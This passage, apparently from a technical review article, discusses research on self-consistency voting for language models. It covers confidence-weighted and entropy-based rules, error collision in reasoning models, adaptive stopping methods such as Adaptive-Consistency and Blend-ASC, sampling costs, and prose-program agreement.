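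Both branches of this rule return a plurality answer, so if the first eight samples agree on a mistake, the software returns it early. Agreement was also a poor indicator of whether the plurality answer was right. When at least three-quarters of a question's samples agreed, Qwen's plurality answer was right about half the time and Llama's 29 per cent of the time.

The other rule used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is low when the model strongly favours one. The software averaged the entropy over every token in four samples. If the average was low, it returned the most common answer among the four; otherwise, it ran the full vote. This rule also left accuracy unchanged on the 151 test questions.

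Bahuguna traced the failure to averaging entropy over the whole reply. In a later run, Qwen's replies averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. That token's entropy averaged 0.0536, but excluding it only changed the average for the reply from 0.2232 to 0.2237. The rule was therefore measuring almost entirely how predictable the prose was.

Measuring confidence at the answer token did not solve the problem. Bahuguna compared the probability of the letter Qwen wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the plurality answer, the median odds in favour of the written letter were at least 780 million to one. The chain of thought seems to have already determined the answer by the time the model writes it.

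In the same measurement, Bahuguna pooled samples from all the questions and found that right answers were 5.9 percentage points more likely than wrong ones to have very high odds. Between right and wrong samples for the same question, the difference disappeared (−1.4 points, with an interval that included zero). High odds therefore weakly indicate which questions the model tends to get right. This matters for every scheme of this kind, because voting has to select from conflicting answers to one question, and the odds did not help with that.

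### Reasoning makes errors fewer and more alike

Bahuguna tried to repeat the study with three reasoning models, but could not get enough complete answers from commercial services on a small budget. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models locally and so could compare the same models with reasoning on and off. Althoubi calculated collision, the chance that two wrong answers coincide, by counting matching pairs. If a question has n wrong samples, and n(a) of them give the answer a, then

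collision = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose five samples misread the plumber's invoice, three of them giving 960.00 and two 800.00. Collision is then (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4.

The table shows collision and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the model's eight samples are right. AMC is a school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a knowledge test with ten options per question.

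| Test | Model | Collision, reasoning off / on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 / 0.51 | 11.4% / 3.4% |
| | 32B | 0.30 / 0.49 | 11.8% / 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 / 0.26 | 79.8% / 17.0% |
| | 32B | 0.10 / 0.19 | 78.7% / 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 / 0.25 | 30.5% / 6.0% |
| | 32B | 0.16 / 0.59 | 31.4% / 4.8% |
| GPQA | 8B | 0.65 / 0.77 | 47.0% / 33.9% |
| | 32B | 0.61 / 0.74 | 38.8% / 27.3% |
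| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 / 0.75 | 21.4% / 15.0% |
| | 32B | 0.59 / 0.77 | 18.6% / 11.4% |

Collision rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, the probability of this would be only 1 in 1,024, but that figure overstates the evidence because the comparisons involve only two models, and four of the confidence intervals include the possibility of no change. On open-ended mathematics, the models also gave fewer different answers with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the number fell from 522 to 339.

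Voting should help less when wrong samples concentrate on the same answers, and there is some sign of this among questions that one to three of the eight samples answered correctly. For the smaller model, voting picked the right answer on 13.0 per cent of these questions with reasoning off and 6.7 per cent with reasoning on. For the larger model, the figures were 20.1 and 14.9 per cent. There were too few such questions to rule out chance.

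However, reasoning reduced the number of questions that models mostly got wrong by a factor of 2.7 on average, and voting produced a wrong answer on at most 0.2 per cent of the questions that a model mostly got right.

The two effects roughly cancel out in total accuracy. Across eight models, including some from the Olmo and Gemma families, voting removed 25.0 per cent of errors on MATH-500 for the four reasoning models and 24.9 per cent for the other four. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors to correct. On the other four tests, voting helped the reasoning models more, removing 16.3 per cent of their errors compared with 9.1 per cent for the others.

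Althoubi also proposes that concentrated errors explain why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed. That can be only part of the explanation, since Bahuguna's models had no reasoning mode to concentrate their errors further. However, collision on GPQA was above 0.6 even with reasoning off. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so any model's errors will often coincide.

### Why confidence weights rarely change the winner

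Instead of skipping the vote, one can give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. As the previous section reported, none of Althoubi's 280 tests of this idea showed an improvement over the plain count after correction for the number of tests. Even before the correction, only five tests fell below the usual 5 per cent threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance alone.

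Simple arithmetic explains why weights have so little effect. If the leading answer has n₁ votes with an average weight of w₁, and its rival has n₂ votes with an average weight of w₂, the rival wins only if

w₂ / w₁ > n₁ / n₂.

When votes are weighted by confidence and eight samples split five to three, the three minority votes must weigh at least two-thirds more on average than the other five to change the result. Confidence seldom differs that much between answers to the same question. In the few cases where Althoubi's weighted and plain votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 per cent of the time.

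A developer also has to know whether a high value of a signal suggests a right answer or a wrong one. Althoubi fitted a formula to predict correctness from six signals. For Qwen3 8B, a high probability on the answer token raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. Both modes use the same weights, so a signal tested in one mode of a model may mislead in another.

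### Keeping only the most confident samples

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report much better results with a method called DeepConf. It scores each token by

C = −(1/k) × Σ log P(j),

where the sum runs over the k most probable tokens at that position. The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

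DeepConf can average this score over the whole chain of thought, as earlier methods did. It can also use only the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident stretches, since a single bad step can ruin an otherwise confident solution. It then keeps the highest-scoring 10 or 90 per cent of samples and takes a weighted vote among them.

Fu and colleagues tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on GPQA and on mathematics competitions, including HMMT, which is run by students at Harvard and MIT. This table shows some of the results with 512 samples. In the last column, the software kept the 51 or so samples that were most confident over their last 2,048 tokens:

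| Model | Test | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted by whole chain | Top 10% by ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| | GPQA | 62.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| | GPQA | 68.9% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
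| GPT-OSS 120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

These results agree with Althoubi's on weighting. In all 14 combinations of model and test in the study, weighting by the whole chain changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The improvement comes from discarding samples. Althoubi did not test this, and could hardly have done so with eight samples per question, since 10 per cent of eight is less than one. Discarding samples is like giving most of them zero weight, so it can overturn a lead that mild weights cannot.

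Keeping only the top 10 per cent of samples, ranked by their endings, raised accuracy in 11 of the 14 combinations and lowered it in three, with an average gain of about 2.3 points. Most of that gain comes from DeepSeek 8B. The competitions are short, with 30 problems in HMMT, so the gain of 14.3 points there is about four problems and GPT-OSS's loss of 4.0 points is about one. Fu and colleagues repeated each measurement 64 times, but they redrew samples for the same problems, which does not show whether the method would work as well on new ones. They attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confident and wrong, and suggest keeping 90 per cent as the safer choice, which usually gives results close to those of the plain vote.

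Another version abandons a chain as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold set from the first 16 samples, and stops sampling once one answer has 95 per cent of the weighted vote. With the stricter threshold, it generated 44 to 85 per cent fewer tokens. Its accuracy ranged from 7.8 points above the plain vote to 0.9 points below it.

Strict confidence filtering lowered accuracy in a test by Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), reported in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They drew 128 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Keeping only the most confident 10 per cent, about 13 votes, cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 81.7 per cent to 73.3 or 74.7, depending on the confidence measure. On GSM8K and harder mathematics, accuracy fell by one to two points. Keeping 90 per cent made almost no difference.

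Liu and colleagues blame the small number of votes left after filtering, and note that DeepConf's original tests kept about 51. That may be right, but they did not compare the filter with 13 samples chosen at random, so the filter may also have favoured worse samples. They propose instead a small network that learns from labelled answers how confidence rises and falls in good and bad chains. Weighting votes by its scores beat the plain vote by 0.3 to 0.7 points, or about one or two of the 300 questions in each test.

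A more promising signal is whether the model reaches the same answer when it redoes part of its reasoning. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proposes cutting a chain of thought partway through, letting the model finish it again, and giving more weight to answers that recur. Suppose 40 per cent of samples give the right answer and 60 per cent give the same wrong one, so a plain vote fails. If right chains reproduce their answer 80 per cent of the time and wrong ones 50 per cent, and only reproduced answers count, the right answer leads by 0.32 to 0.30. The paper proves that, for questions with two possible answers, the method improves on plain voting when right chains reproduce their answer at a higher rate than wrong ones.

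According to Bahuguna, right answers came back more often in all 20 combinations of reasoning model and test. The signal also helped tell right samples from wrong ones for the same question, which the odds at the answer token had failed to do, though its performance ranged from barely better than chance to fairly good. It requires extra generation for every sample.

### Skipping the vote in very small models

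Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied models small enough to run on a phone, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion. They compared greedy decoding with a vote among five samples, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. They also tested compressed versions that store each weight in 4 bits. "Helped" means that the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer, and "hurt" that it replaced a right one:

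| Model | Test | Greedy | Vote | Helped | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
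| | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting's accuracy equals greedy accuracy plus the share of problems voting helps minus the share it hurts. A perfect rule for choosing between the two methods would use voting except where it hurts, so it would beat always voting by exactly the share hurt. Voting is still more accurate than greedy decoding in seven of the eight rows. The exception is compressed Qwen on MATH-500, where the difference is six problems out of 200 in a single run.

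In 80 to 90 per cent of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so these cases don't look like a model confidently repeating one mistake. The right answer was often among the five samples but lost narrowly or on a tie-break. Some of these losses are due to chance in a small sample, and more votes would remove them where the right answer is the model's most probable one. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples would fix the problem, but they tested only five.

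A simple statistical model was trained to predict from the greedy answer whether a vote would help. It uses 12 signals, such as the language model's confidence, the length of its reply and the number of digits in the problem. The best rule for each language model skipped 45 to 99 per cent of the votes, which removed 36 to 79 per cent of the generated replies.

The rule saves computation but is slightly less accurate than always voting. It kept 98.1 to 98.8 per cent of the accuracy of always voting, and the lower bounds of the confidence intervals are between 76 and 86 per cent. Yang and colleagues also chose the threshold on the same problems they used to report the result, which tends to overstate how well the rule works. For compressed Qwen, the best rule used confidence alone and skipped 99.3 per cent of votes, which is practically the same as never voting.

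### Rescuing a right answer that lost the vote

A vote can fail even though the model has produced the right answer several times. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, measured this gap with 24 samples per question. They used GSM8K, MATH-500 and 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. "Best of two" is the accuracy of someone who always picks correctly between the two most common answers, which nobody can do without the answer key:

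| Model | Test | Greedy | Vote | Best of two | ARBITER | Rescued / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 84.7% | 91.8% | 95.7% | 92.6% | 20 / 9 |
| | MMLU | 63.3% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 9 / 5 |
| | MATH-500 | 41.6% | 51.6% | 60.8% | 54.6% | 19 / 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 94.5% | 97.3% | 94.8% | 9 / 5 |
| | MMLU | 79.6% | 94.8% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 3 / 2 |
| | MATH-500 | 71.4% | 69.2% | 76.6% | 69.2% | 4 / 4 |
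| Phi-4 | GSM8K | 94.9% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 96.4% | 6 / 2 |
| | MMLU | 87.8% | 92.6% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 3 / 0 |
| | MATH-500 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 78.2% | 73.2% | 5 / 4 |

ARBITER, their method, tries to pick the right one of the two leading answers using only the same model. The model first solves the question 24 more times, stating each time what it takes the question to be asking. It then solves it about four more times with an interpretation behind one of the competing answers as a hint. If the leader has b₁, f₁ and g₁ votes in the original, restated and hinted rounds, and the runner-up has b₂, f₂ and g₂, the software calculates

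Δ = log((b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)) + r × log((f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)) + s × log((g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)).

Here r is the share of restated attempts that gave either of the two answers, and s is the same share for hinted attempts, so a round with many other answers counts for less. The software switches to the runner-up only if Δ is above zero.

In one case, the wrong answer had 18 original votes and the right one had 4, so the first term is log(5/19), or −1.34. The right answer won the restated round 13 to 8, which adds 0.39, and the hinted round 4 to 0, which adds 1.61. The total is 0.66, so the software switched to the right answer. Without the four hinted attempts, it would have kept the wrong one.

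Over the nine combinations, ARBITER changed 168 of the vote's answers. It corrected 78 wrong answers, replaced 35 correct answers with wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another on the remaining 55 questions. The net gain of 43 is about 16 per cent of the 273 questions that a perfect choice between the top two answers would have added, or 0.7 points of accuracy overall. ARBITER also takes about 28 further attempts per question. Drawing more ordinary samples instead did not help on GSM8K, where a vote among 56 was no better than a vote among 24 for any of the three models.

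Cai and colleagues also tried many direct corrections, and most made the results worse. When Qwen3 4B reviewed its own solutions on GSM8K, accuracy after the vote fell from 94.7 to 93.1 per cent. Asking it to judge summaries of the competing answers corrected the result on one question but made it wrong on six. When a vote is already right 95 per cent of the time, a correction is more likely to encounter a right answer than a mistake, so ARBITER treats the original result as correct unless the new evidence clearly outweighs it.

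A developer with labelled answers can train a separate program to choose among the sampled answers. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model on features such as an answer's share of the votes, its length, how close its meaning is to the other answers, and whether the reasoning chains behind it have similar steps. Asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, Llama 3.1 8B answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the right answer, 42 times. "Stephen King" was also closest in meaning to the answers overall, so that feature alone would not have helped, and the ranking model has to combine several.

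The trained ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote with 99 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, books and other subjects, many of them obscure. With equal numbers of samples, the ranker was about 4 to 6.5 points ahead. On MATH-500, it was only competitive with the other methods.

### Larger models

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one hard test, and the study of when to skip the vote used models with at most 1 billion. Althoubi's results cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, and DeepConf's up to 120 billion. In DeepConf, Fu and colleagues did not count the questions that voting made worse, but their averages give a rough upper limit. With 512 votes, accuracy on nearly every question is close to zero or 100 per cent, so voting can have harmed at most about as many questions as it got wrong. That limit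 is about 28 per cent for Qwen3 32B on GPQA, compared with 56.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B on the same test, and about two problems in 30 for GPT-OSS 120B on HMMT. In all 14 of their combinations of model and test, the plain vote was more accurate on average than a single sample.

Stronger models still give a wrong answer more often than the right one on some questions. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues gave financial questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two large commercial models since replaced by newer ones. The models answered about nine in ten correctly. But in 60 per cent of the errors, or about 6 per cent of all the questions, the model gave consistent answers at least 80 per cent of the time when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers did not sample repeatedly from one prompt, so the result does not measure self-consistency directly, but a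 vote across the rewordings would still have chosen the wrong answer in most of those cases.

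## What do extra samples cost, and what do they still gain?

The computation needed for self-consistency grows almost in proportion to the number of samples, because the model writes a complete chain of thought for each one. But a server can process the prompt once, store the intermediate results and start every sample from them.

Output tokens usually make up most of the bill for a reasoning model. For *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) collected about 560,000 answers that eleven open-weight reasoning models gave to competition mathematics and science questions. GPT-OSS 20B averaged about 3,600 tokens per answer, and the other models averaged between 3,300 and 26,500, though the models did not all answer the same questions.

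Suppose a provider charges 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. If the prompt with the plumber's invoice has 1,000 tokens and each reply has 3,600, the prompt costs 0.2 cents and each reply 3.6 cents:

| Samples | One invoice | 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents | $38 |
| 5 | 18.2 cents | $182 |
| 10 | 36.2 cents | $362 |
| 40 | $1.44 | $1,442 |

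If the provider charged for the prompt with every sample, ten samples would cost 38 cents, only 5 per cent more than if it charged for the prompt once. Sharing the prompt across samples saves much more when the input is a long contract and the reply is short.

The dollar cost of extra samples varies widely between models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) estimated the cost of 26 samples for each of 100 school arithmetic problems at $2 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and $50 for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 0.08 and 1.9 cents per sample.

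Sampling in parallel saves time but not money. If the company requests ten samples at once, it waits only for the slowest reply, but the server still generates all ten and the provider charges for all of them.

### What voting adds on recent models

*Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Loo, 2025) tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MATH-500, Pro solved 98 per cent of the problems with one sample, 99.2 per cent with three and 99.6 per cent with 15. With 20 samples, Flash-Lite gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Token use rose almost in proportion to the number of samples.

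These gains amount to very few questions. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 rows, so 1.6 points is four questions and 0.4 points is one. Even if the extra samples corrected four answers and introduced no errors, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight. Loo reports no significance tests. The study also had a second model read all the chains of thought and choose the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes, so the results may differ from those of standard self-consistency.

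Loo first concluded that self-consistency remains useful but that large numbers of samples add too little to justify the extra computation. In a revised version, with "Losing Its Edge" in its title, Loo is more critical. The milder conclusion fits the measurements better, since a test on which one sample scores 98 per cent can't show much about how useful voting is. Loo concedes that the tests may have been too easy.

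Mehta used an ordinary vote on 100 GSM8K problems. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large from one sample if voting had no effect:

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples | p-value, 5 / 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% | 0.03 / 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% | 0.39 / 0.80 |

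Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With eight comparisons, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one would pass by luck. If the gain is real, the four extra samples per problem produced 12 more right answers for about $2.30 in total, or 19 cents per additional right answer, by Mehta's cost estimates.

Mehta concludes that voting harms Claude, but a fall of about four problems in 100 could easily be due to chance. A score of 74.3 per cent is also impossible with 100 problems, so some results may be missing. The 78 per cent score is surprisingly low for large models, given that the much smaller Qwen3 4B scored 90.7 per cent on the same test with greedy decoding in Cai and colleagues' study. Mehta capped replies at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text when no answer was marked, so some of the errors may be cut-off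 or misread replies.

### Does voting make the reasoning more faithful?

Mehta mainly asked whether extra samples make chains of thought more faithful, meaning that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The test compares the number at the end of the chain with the number the model gives when it answers without explanation. If the two differ, the reasoning changed the answer, and the chain counts as faithful. Claude's score rose from 0.27 with one sample to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with 20. Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains.

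That explanation can't be right for independent samples. The prompt and temperature were the same in all three settings, and the model writes each chain without seeing the others, so the average chain should score the same whether the software draws one or 20. The change is too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the runs, such as how the answers were read or which model version the service ran.

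The test is also weak on easy problems. When the model can give the right number without reasoning, every correct chain counts as unfaithful and every mistaken one as faithful, so a high score may mean only that the chains contain many errors. The other three models' scores changed by at most about 0.1, and the study gives no good evidence that voting affects faithfulness.

### Why hard questions still gain

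Voting can improve accuracy only on questions that single samples sometimes get wrong. A model whose single samples are right 98 per cent of the time on average can therefore gain at most two percentage points, however many samples it draws.

Komiyama and colleagues drew at least 80 answers per question and used them to estimate the accuracy of a vote with unlimited samples. The table gives the accuracy of one sample and then of the unlimited vote:

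| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.8 / 96.0 | 64.2 / 72.2 | 74.4 / 90.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 87.8 / 94.4 | 65.8 / 72.7 | 64.3 / 83.3 |
| MetaStone-S1 32B | 94.7 / 95.0 | 67.0 / 70.7 | 74.7 / 80.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.4 / 96.0 | 72.0 / 73.2 | 85.8 / 90.0 |

Extra samples raised scores by an average of about 2 points on MATH-500, 4.5 on GPQA and 12 on AIME 2025, across all the models tested on each set. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, but all eleven models improved on it.

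Nearly all of the gain from voting on AIME comes from problems of middling difficulty. A single sample from GPT-OSS 20B solves 22.3 of the 30 problems on average, and the unlimited vote solves 27. Voting gained about 4.6 problems on the 16 of middling difficulty. On one of these, only 17 of 85 samples were right, but the vote still succeeded because no wrong answer was as common. On 11 easier problems, at least 95 per cent of samples were already right, and voting gained only about 0.2 of a problem in total. On the other three, the most common answer was wrong, and voting lost 0.2 of a problem.

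As models improve, questions move from the middle group to the easy group, so the gain from voting on a fixed test shrinks. Harder tests add new questions to the middle group. For instance, GPT-OSS 120B gained 14 points from voting on HMMT in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

The first few samples bring most of the gain. On AIME 2025, a vote among five answers from GPT-OSS 20B was right 85.4 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of the way from the model's single-answer accuracy to what unlimited voting would achieve. When Komiyama and colleagues instead asked the model itself to choose among five answers, it scored at most 82.9 per cent, and three separately trained scoring models scored about 80 per cent. A method that always picked a right answer when the five included one would have scored 91.0 per cent.

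### Stopping once the leader is safe

If the first four readings of an invoice all give 760.00, another 36 are unlikely to change the result. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws samples one at a time and stops when the most common answer is statistically unlikely to be overtaken.

The rule looks only at the two most common answers. If they have v₁ and v₂ votes, the software treats the leader's true share of the votes between the two as an unknown number with a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. This is the standard Bayesian result when every share was equally plausible at the start. The software stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half reaches a threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of samples. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the leader needs:

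| Votes for the runner-up | Votes the leader needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |

In the earlier example, ten readings of the plumber's invoice gave seven votes for 760.00 and two for 960.00. The probability at that point is 94.5 per cent, so the software would draw at least one more sample.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the method with three models on 17 sets of reasoning and programming tasks. It used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than voting with a fixed number of samples, and average accuracy fell by less than 0.1 per cent. *Let's Sample Step by Step* reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

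The threshold does not guarantee the same error rate on every question. If a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, then in 2.6 per cent of cases its first four samples will all give the less common answer, and the rule will stop sampling. The software also checks after every sample, so an early lead that arose by chance can end the vote at any of several points.

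Komiyama and colleagues' stopping rule considers all the answers seen so far and leaves some probability for answers that have not appeared yet. From the vote counts, the software estimates P, the probability that the leader really is the model's most common answer. If s different answers have appeared, it calculates the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the votes favour the leader:

BF = s × P / (1 − P).

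With two different answers and P = 0.98, the factor is 2 × 0.98 / 0.02 = 98. The software stops sampling when the factor reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold requires more samples. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the result approaches that of a vote with unlimited samples as the threshold and the maximum number of samples grow.

With GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, an average of three samples under this rule matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because it mostly skips samples on easy questions, where replies tend to be short. In Komiyama and colleagues' comparisons, the rule always did at least as well as Adaptive-Consistency and sometimes better.

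Another option is to give confident replies more weight when deciding whether to stop sampling. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this with plain counting for three models on two mathematics tests. Weighting reduced computation by 18 to 41 per cent. Accuracy fell by up to 0.7 points in five of the six comparisons and rose by 1 point in the other.

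Any rule that waits for one sample to finish before drawing the next takes longer than drawing the samples in parallel. If a reply takes 20 seconds, 40 parallel samples could finish in little more than 20 seconds on a server with enough capacity, while seven drawn one after another take 140 seconds. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, a method from 2024, reduces the wait by drawing samples in small groups and stopping when all the answers in a group agree. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (Sultan and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method that starts all the samples together and abandons some before they are finished. This saved 10 to 35 per cent of the tokens in many of the paper's tests, less than the sequential rules save.

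### Giving more samples to close contests

A company with a thousand invoices to read overnight can also move samples from one invoice to another. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, worked out how much this can help.

By the bound given earlier, the chance that a vote among m samples misses the model's most probable answer falls roughly as exp(−gm), where g = (√p₁ − √p₂)² is the margin between the top two answers. Over a whole test, the margins differ, and the average error is

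E(m) = ∫ exp(−gm) f(g) dg,

where f(g) describes how common each margin is.

Questions with small margins determine how this average behaves. The margin is the square of √p₁ − √p₂. If that difference is spread evenly near zero, the share of questions with a margin below some small g is proportional to √g, which makes f(g) proportional to 1/√g. The integral is then proportional to 1/√m. Under this power law, halving the remaining error takes four times as many samples, even though the error on each question falls exponentially. Feng and colleagues found power laws on real tests with free-form answers, though the exponents differed. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

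Someone who knew every question's margin in advance could make the error fall as 1/m, so doubling the samples would halve it. The best plan gives few samples to questions with wide margins, many to those with narrow margins, and none to those with the narrowest, because those samples would reduce the error more on other questions.

Nobody knows the margins in advance, so Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, estimates them as it samples. It gives each new sample to the question whose leading answer is most uncertain. At first it measures this uncertainty with the Adaptive-Consistency probability. As it uses up the budget, it gradually switches to a stricter measure that works better with many samples. It stops giving samples to a question that has received 16 times the average number of samples.

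At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC needed an average of 6 to 26 samples per question, depending on the model and test, to match the accuracy of a fixed vote of 64 samples. Feng and colleagues report that it reduced the number of samples by an average factor of 6.8, compared with 5.9 for their version of Adaptive-Consistency. At a temperature of 1.0, the factors were 3.1 and 2.6. The comparison includes only questions where the model's most common answer is right. A real set of invoices would also include questions where that answer is wrong, and close votes on those would use up part of the sample budget. The method also shares samples across a batch of questions, so it doesn't suit a service that answers one customer at a time.

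### Agreement between prose and a program

Samples from one prompt often repeat the same reasoning in slightly different words. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, therefore ask the model for both an ordinary chain of thought and a short program, which a computer runs to get the answer. Chains of thought tend to contain arithmetic errors, while programs calculate correctly but may use the wrong formula. If both give the same answer, neither kind of error is likely.

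The fastest version alternates between prose and programs and stops as soon as any prose answer matches any program's answer. It also stops if one answer's lead becomes statistically safe under the Adaptive-Consistency rule. A more cautious version stops on a match only if it is between the first prose answer and the first program's answer.

Saparkhan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of 500 mathematical and financial questions. The table gives averages over all of them, with the prompt counted again for every sample:

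| Method | Samples | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 40 prose solutions | 40 | 81,700 | 84.6% |
| Early-Stopping Self-Consistency | 9.1 | 21,400 | 84.6% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 7.2 | 15,100 | 84.6% |
| Best vote among 20 prose solutions and 20 programs | 40 | 78,400 | 85.7% |
| Stop at any match | 4.3 | 8,300 | 85.4% |
| Stop only if the first pair matches | 6.3 | 12,600 | 85.6% |

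The first pair matched on 78.6 per cent of the questions, so two samples were enough for those. Stopping at any match used 9.3 times fewer samples than the 40-sample prose vote and was 0.8 points more accurate. That gain came from including programs, since stopping early was 0.3 points less accurate than the full mixed vote. Two matching prose solutions were a less reliable signal, and stopping on them lowered accuracy.

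The method needs a model that writes good programs and a question that a program can answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write both kinds of solution scored 49.8 per cent on the MATH test when sampling stopped at any match, compared with 51.4 per cent for the full prose vote. Each program took about 0.4 seconds to run.

### Fewer samples, same mistakes

All these stopping rules are meant to predict the result of a longer vote, and none checks whether that result is correct. Saparkhan and colleagues call an answer "safe" if it is right or if the full vote would be wrong too. When the prose solution and the program gave the same answer, it was safe in this sense at least 99 per cent of the time for every model. But when the model misreads a question, both solutions can contain the same mistake. In one of their examples, both treated the year a company broke even as its first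 profitable year.

On one AIME 2025 problem, 14 of GPT-OSS 20B's 85 samples gave the right answer, 240, but more gave 188. A stricter stopping rule would only make the model return 188 more reliably. Correcting the error requires a different source of answers. Phi-4-reasoning gave 240 in only 30 per cent of its samples, but this was still its most common answer. When Komiyama and colleagues drew 70 per cent of the votes from GPT-OSS and 30 per cent from Phi-4, the accuracy of a vote over unlimited samples rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent, or one more problem solved out of 30.

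Such mixtures do not always help. Komiyama and colleagues chose the best weights for 165 combinations of three models on the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 one. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 64 per cent of cases.

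## Is agreement between samples evidence that an answer is right?

A company can use agreement between samples to decide which answers to act on. For example, its accounting software might pay an invoice if at least nine of ten samples give the same total, and otherwise send it to a clerk or abstain, meaning that it returns no answer. A higher threshold sends more invoices to the clerk and should leave fewer mistakes among those paid automatically. How well this works depends on how often the samples agree on a wrong answer, which varies widely between models and tasks.

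### Calibration and AUROC

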